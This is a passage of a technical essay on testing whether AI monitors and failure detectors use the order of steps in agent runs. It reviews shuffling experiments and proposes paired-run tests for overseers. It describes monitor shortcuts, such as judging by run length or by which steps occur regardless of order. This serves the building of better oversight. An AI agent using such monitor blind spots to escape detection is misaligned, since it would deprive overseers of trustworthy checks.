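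Some state features depend on order. On SWE-agent, the feature with the most weight was whether the run ended by submitting a solution, though the last step alone is enough to determine this. Another feature was how varied the activities were in the first half of the run. The improvement from 0.702 to 0.790 therefore reflects a mixture of order, content and the final snapshot.

Cho and colleagues argue that their states capture order because runs with identical activity counts but different orders end up in different states. This isn't always true. For example, "list, back up, delete, verify" and "list, delete, back up, verify" both end in the "verify" state and visit each activity's state once, so they differ only in the moves between states.

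They also trained a plain multilayer neural network, a recurrent network and a transformer. Replacing their "sequence features" (activity counts, run length and a measure of variety) with state features improved the AUC in 20 of 21 comparisons. For the recurrent network, it rose from 0.762 to 0.793 on SWE-agent and from 0.698 to 0.789 on customer-service runs for a shop. The networks could have processed ordered steps but didn't receive them, so the comparison can't show what reading the steps in order would add.

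The order-free summary was already quite informative. Here it is beside the main predictor, which also uses how surprising each move between activities is:

| Runs | Plain network, order-free summary | Plain network, state features | Main predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, telecom | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.946 |
| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 0.878 | 0.920 | 0.886 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 0.848 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
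| Customer service, airline | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| SWE-agent | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.747 | 0.800 | 0.752 |
| SWE-smith | 0.663 | 0.699 | 0.636 |

The main predictor beats the order-free summary by at most 0.034 and does worse on two of the seven sets. The two use different kinds of classifier, so these small differences mean little. The telecom row should be read with particular caution, because a linear classifier using only the activity counts reached just 0.786 on that set in another experiment in the paper.

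Agent runs have a strong order. Across five datasets, knowing the latest activity reduced the uncertainty about the next one from an average of 2.44 bits to 0.93. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the activities within runs, the automaton rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. But a detector can be very sensitive to order without being able to predict failure from it. The share of a run that the automaton could follow predicted failure no better than chance, because failed runs mostly contain the same familiar transitions between activities as successful ones.

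These results don't show that order is irrelevant to agent failures. An activity name such as "edit" leaves out which file the agent edited and what it changed, and a coding agent can follow a sensible procedure and still write the wrong code. As in the log studies, how much order can contribute depends on which failures are in the data.

### When order is the shortcut

A model can also rely on order too much. Robotics researchers use vision-language models to score how close a robot is to finishing its task throughout a video. In successful demonstrations, later frames are usually closer to the goal, so a model can look accurate by raising its score steadily. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that any score that rises with time passes the common test of agreement with frame order. For example, a model that scored every ten-frame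 video 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% would pass perfectly, but it would give the same scores if the robot dropped a cup in frame six.

To counter this, Ma and colleagues introduced GVL in 2024. The method shuffles the frames before the model estimates how complete the task is in each. Shuffling removes the order cue, which the model uses too readily, so the model can't simply count upwards and has to use what each frame shows.

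Shuffling also removes information that a progress score may need. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that progress can depend on earlier actions and on whether the robot has undone them, and that one frame may not show this. For example, a robot that has to press a button three times may look the same after the first press as after the third.

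Several newer reward models keep the frames in order, but their training is designed to weaken the time cue. ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame and trains on rewound videos, in which progress falls. RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left until completion, samples frames at random times, shuffles some of them and limits which parts of the input its predictions can attend to. Rewound videos are an imperfect substitute for real failures, though, because a real failure, such as dropping a cup, happens forwards in time.

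Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on a new benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos, labeled with the conditions that hold at each moment. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole runs, but the moment-by-moment scores followed how far the run had advanced more closely than the actual state of the task. One model, RoboReward, filtered finished runs well but was the worst at detecting lost progress.

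Run length could play the same role for an overseer of software agents. In Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data, failed runs averaged 29 more steps than successful ones, and length alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.659. An overseer that raised its suspicion score with every step would therefore do better than chance on these runs, even if it ignored what the agent did.

The order of the evidence can also influence a verdict when it should be irrelevant. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that most of the model judges tested changed some verdicts when the same evidence was reordered. A change in verdict after reordering is therefore not enough to show that a judge understands the sequence of events.

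### Shuffling controls that go wrong

Some measures can't change under shuffling. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for signs that a language model is losing its way while it solves a problem. At each step t they compute

I(t) = D(t) + H(t)

where H(t) is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, and D(t) measures how much that prediction differs from the previous one. They then summarise the whole answer by its peak, S = max I(t).

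For Llama-3.2-1B on 300 maths problems, the peak of I(t) predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.657. The AUC was the same after Chen and colleagues shuffled the values of I(t), because shuffling can't change the peak. For example, the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 have a peak of 0.9 in any order. Chen and colleagues point this out, but a reader who saw only the two equal scores might wrongly conclude that the shuffle tested whether order matters.

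Shuffling the model's predictions before computing I(t) tests whether order matters, because D(t) compares neighbouring steps. The shuffle lowered the AUC only to 0.652, and the peak of the entropy alone gave 0.650. The "dynamic instability" in the paper's title therefore depends little on order, at least when it is summarised by its peak.

Chen and colleagues also measured the peak over only the first 50 steps. Shuffling the values then lowered the AUC from 0.664 to 0.617, which they take as a sign that temporal organisation matters. But an answer could have up to 128 steps, so shuffling also changed which values were among the first 50. The model solved only about 37 of the 300 problems, and the confidence interval for the unshuffled AUC runs from 0.545 to 0.769.

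The same problem can affect an agent monitor. The monitor for drifting agents by He and colleagues summarises a run by the 95th percentile of its step scores, which doesn't depend on the order of the scores. To test whether such a monitor uses order, the experimenter has to reorder the steps before the monitor scores them.

Changing the content along with the order causes the opposite error, a drop that looks like reliance on order but isn't. This happened in a control that Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *TRACTA*, report for a benchmark of simulated military-style operations. Each run has 96 time steps, and a recurrent network reads windows of eight. In one task it detects whether a pattern of damage is present at the end of the window, and in another it predicts the pattern up to 12 steps ahead. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers:

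| Task | What the shuffle moved | Ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Steps within each window | 0.686 | 0.675 |
| Pattern detection | Steps across the whole run, before cutting the windows | 0.785 | 0.542 |
| Classification of whole runs | Steps across the whole run | 0.787 | 0.731 |

Romei de Socio and colleagues warn against reading pattern detection's apparent heavy dependence on order as an effect of order, because shuffling the whole run also changes which steps each window contains. After the shuffle, a window of eight steps contains on average only 8 × 8/96, or about 0.7, of its original steps. The rest come from elsewhere in the run, including after the window. Even a model that ignored order would do badly, because the window no longer shows the period the model is supposed to judge. Cutting the windows first and then shuffling inside each one avoids this problem.

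The early-warning test did that, and the score barely fell. History may still matter to the warning, because each step in the data includes a running total of earlier damage and so already contains some history, as a pedestrian's recorded velocity does. The third test is also sound, because a classifier of whole runs receives all the steps either way, but its drop of 0.056 amounts to only about two of the 30 test runs.

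### A test protocol for overseers

The protocol that follows is an original synthesis of controls from the video, log and agent studies, and it has no published results of its own. It begins by applying the information ladder to agent runs:

| What the overseer receives | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The task, without the run | The kind of task gives the verdict away |
| One random step, or the last step | One snapshot is enough |
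| All the steps in random order, without step numbers or timestamps | Several steps are enough in any order |
| The ordered run | The overseer can do the task, by whatever means |

The order gain is the difference between the last two scores on natural runs. As with video, one random order isn't enough, and scrambled input may confuse the overseer. The overseer can also sometimes infer the original order from a shuffled log, since a "file not found" error suggests that a deletion came earlier.

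Pairs of runs that contain the same steps in different orders avoid both problems. Suppose an agent has to replace a user's password using two commands, one that issues the new password and one that cancels the old one. In a routine change, the agent should issue the new password first so that the user doesn't lose access. If someone has stolen the old password, the agent should cancel it first. Both commands return "OK" in either order, and the final state is the same, so whether the agent acted correctly depends only on the order and the instruction.

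The experimenter should create the second run by replaying the actions in the new order from the same starting state, with new observations, step numbers and timestamps, as in Mohammadi's support-desk test. Moving lines in a finished log can produce an impossible record. For example, if someone moves a backup after a deletion but leaves its old message, "214 files saved", an overseer could flag the contradiction without knowing that the backup had to come first.

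Replaying can bring back a static cue, such as an empty archive from the late backup. A simple program can catch this by removing the step numbers and timestamps, sorting the steps of each run alphabetically and comparing the two lists. If the lists differ, the pair doesn't isolate order. The password pair passes this check, while the backup pair usually fails it.

The test needs critical pairs, in which reordering changes the correct verdict, and neutral pairs, in which it doesn't. In a neutral pair, the agent might read two files in either order before summarising them. Half of the neutral pairs should contain a fault unrelated to order, such as a false statement in the summary, so that an overseer can't do well by approving everything. Written rules or a checking program should determine the correct verdicts, since another model judge could share the overseer's weaknesses.

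The correct order also has to vary across the critical pairs. If issuing the new password first were always right, an overseer could approve the familiar sequence without reading the instruction. GPT-4o made this kind of error with rearranged videos of everyday events. The positions of the two commands should also vary, with different numbers of unrelated steps before, between and after them. Otherwise an overseer could work out the answer from a single step at a known position.

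An overseer may infer the order from step numbers or timestamps instead of the sequence of entries, as Molmo2 relied on position numbers. To test this, the experimenter can add a version in which the timestamps contradict the sequence of entries. This version shouldn't count towards the main score, because a contradictory log may deserve a warning whatever actions it records.

### How three overseers would score

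Suppose a test has 100 critical pairs and 100 neutral pairs. A bag reader bases its verdict only on which steps occurred. An erratic judge flags each run with a probability of 50%, whatever it contains. A sound judge uses the order but makes some mistakes. These invented results show how they might score, with the erratic judge's figures as averages over many tests:

| Result | Bag reader | Erratic judge | Sound judge |
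|---|---|---|---|
| Critical pairs: faulty runs flagged | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Critical pairs: sound runs flagged | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Paired discrimination, in points | 0 | 0 | +85 |
| Critical pairs: both verdicts right | 0 | 25 | 86 |
| Critical pairs: verdict changes | 0 | 50 | 87 |
| Neutral pairs: both verdicts right | 90 | 25 | 92 |
| Neutral pairs: verdict changes | 0 | 50 | 4 |

The bag reader must give the same verdict to both runs of a critical pair, so it gets exactly one of them right. On the neutral pairs it is 90% accurate, almost as good as the sound judge. If a benchmark had nine neutral runs for every critical one, the bag reader's accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%, and its failure to use order would be easy to miss.

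The erratic judge changes its verdict in half of the critical pairs and just as often in the neutral pairs, so the changes alone don't show sensitivity to order. They go in the wrong direction as often as in the right one, so paired discrimination, which takes direction into account, is zero on average.

The correct order has to vary across pairs so that a judge that always approves the usual sequence doesn't score well. Such a judge would change its verdict in all 100 critical pairs. If the usual sequence is correct in half of them, the judge gets 50 pairs completely right and 50 completely wrong, so its paired discrimination is also zero.

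A judge that ignores the order of actions can achieve a positive paired discrimination only by luck. In a test of 100 pairs, the erratic judge's result has a standard error of √(0.5/100), or about 7 points, so it will often score +10 and occasionally more than +14. The sound judge's +85 is far outside that range. Language-model judges can also give different verdicts on the same record, so the experimenter should run each record several times to measure this variation.

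An overseer can have low paired discrimination for several reasons. It may lack the information that a stolen password has to be cancelled first, it may misread which command came first, or it may get both right and not combine them. Two further questions help to separate these cases. For the first, the overseer reads a description of the situation, without a run, and says which command should come first. For the second, it reads the run and says which command did come first. An overseer that answers both correctly but still approves the faulty run has the information it needs and isn't using it in its verdict.

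Results should be reported by the number of steps between the two commands. An overseer might judge the password change correctly when the commands are next to each other but fail when 100 other steps separate them. Neutral pairs of the same length would show whether the length of the record itself causes the failure.

Constructed pairs can show whether an overseer can use order, but not how often real failures depend on it. Measuring that requires natural runs, where the experimenter compares the best overseer given shuffled steps with the best one given ordered steps. For a small detector such as Trajectory Guard, the comparison should include a version trained on shuffled runs.
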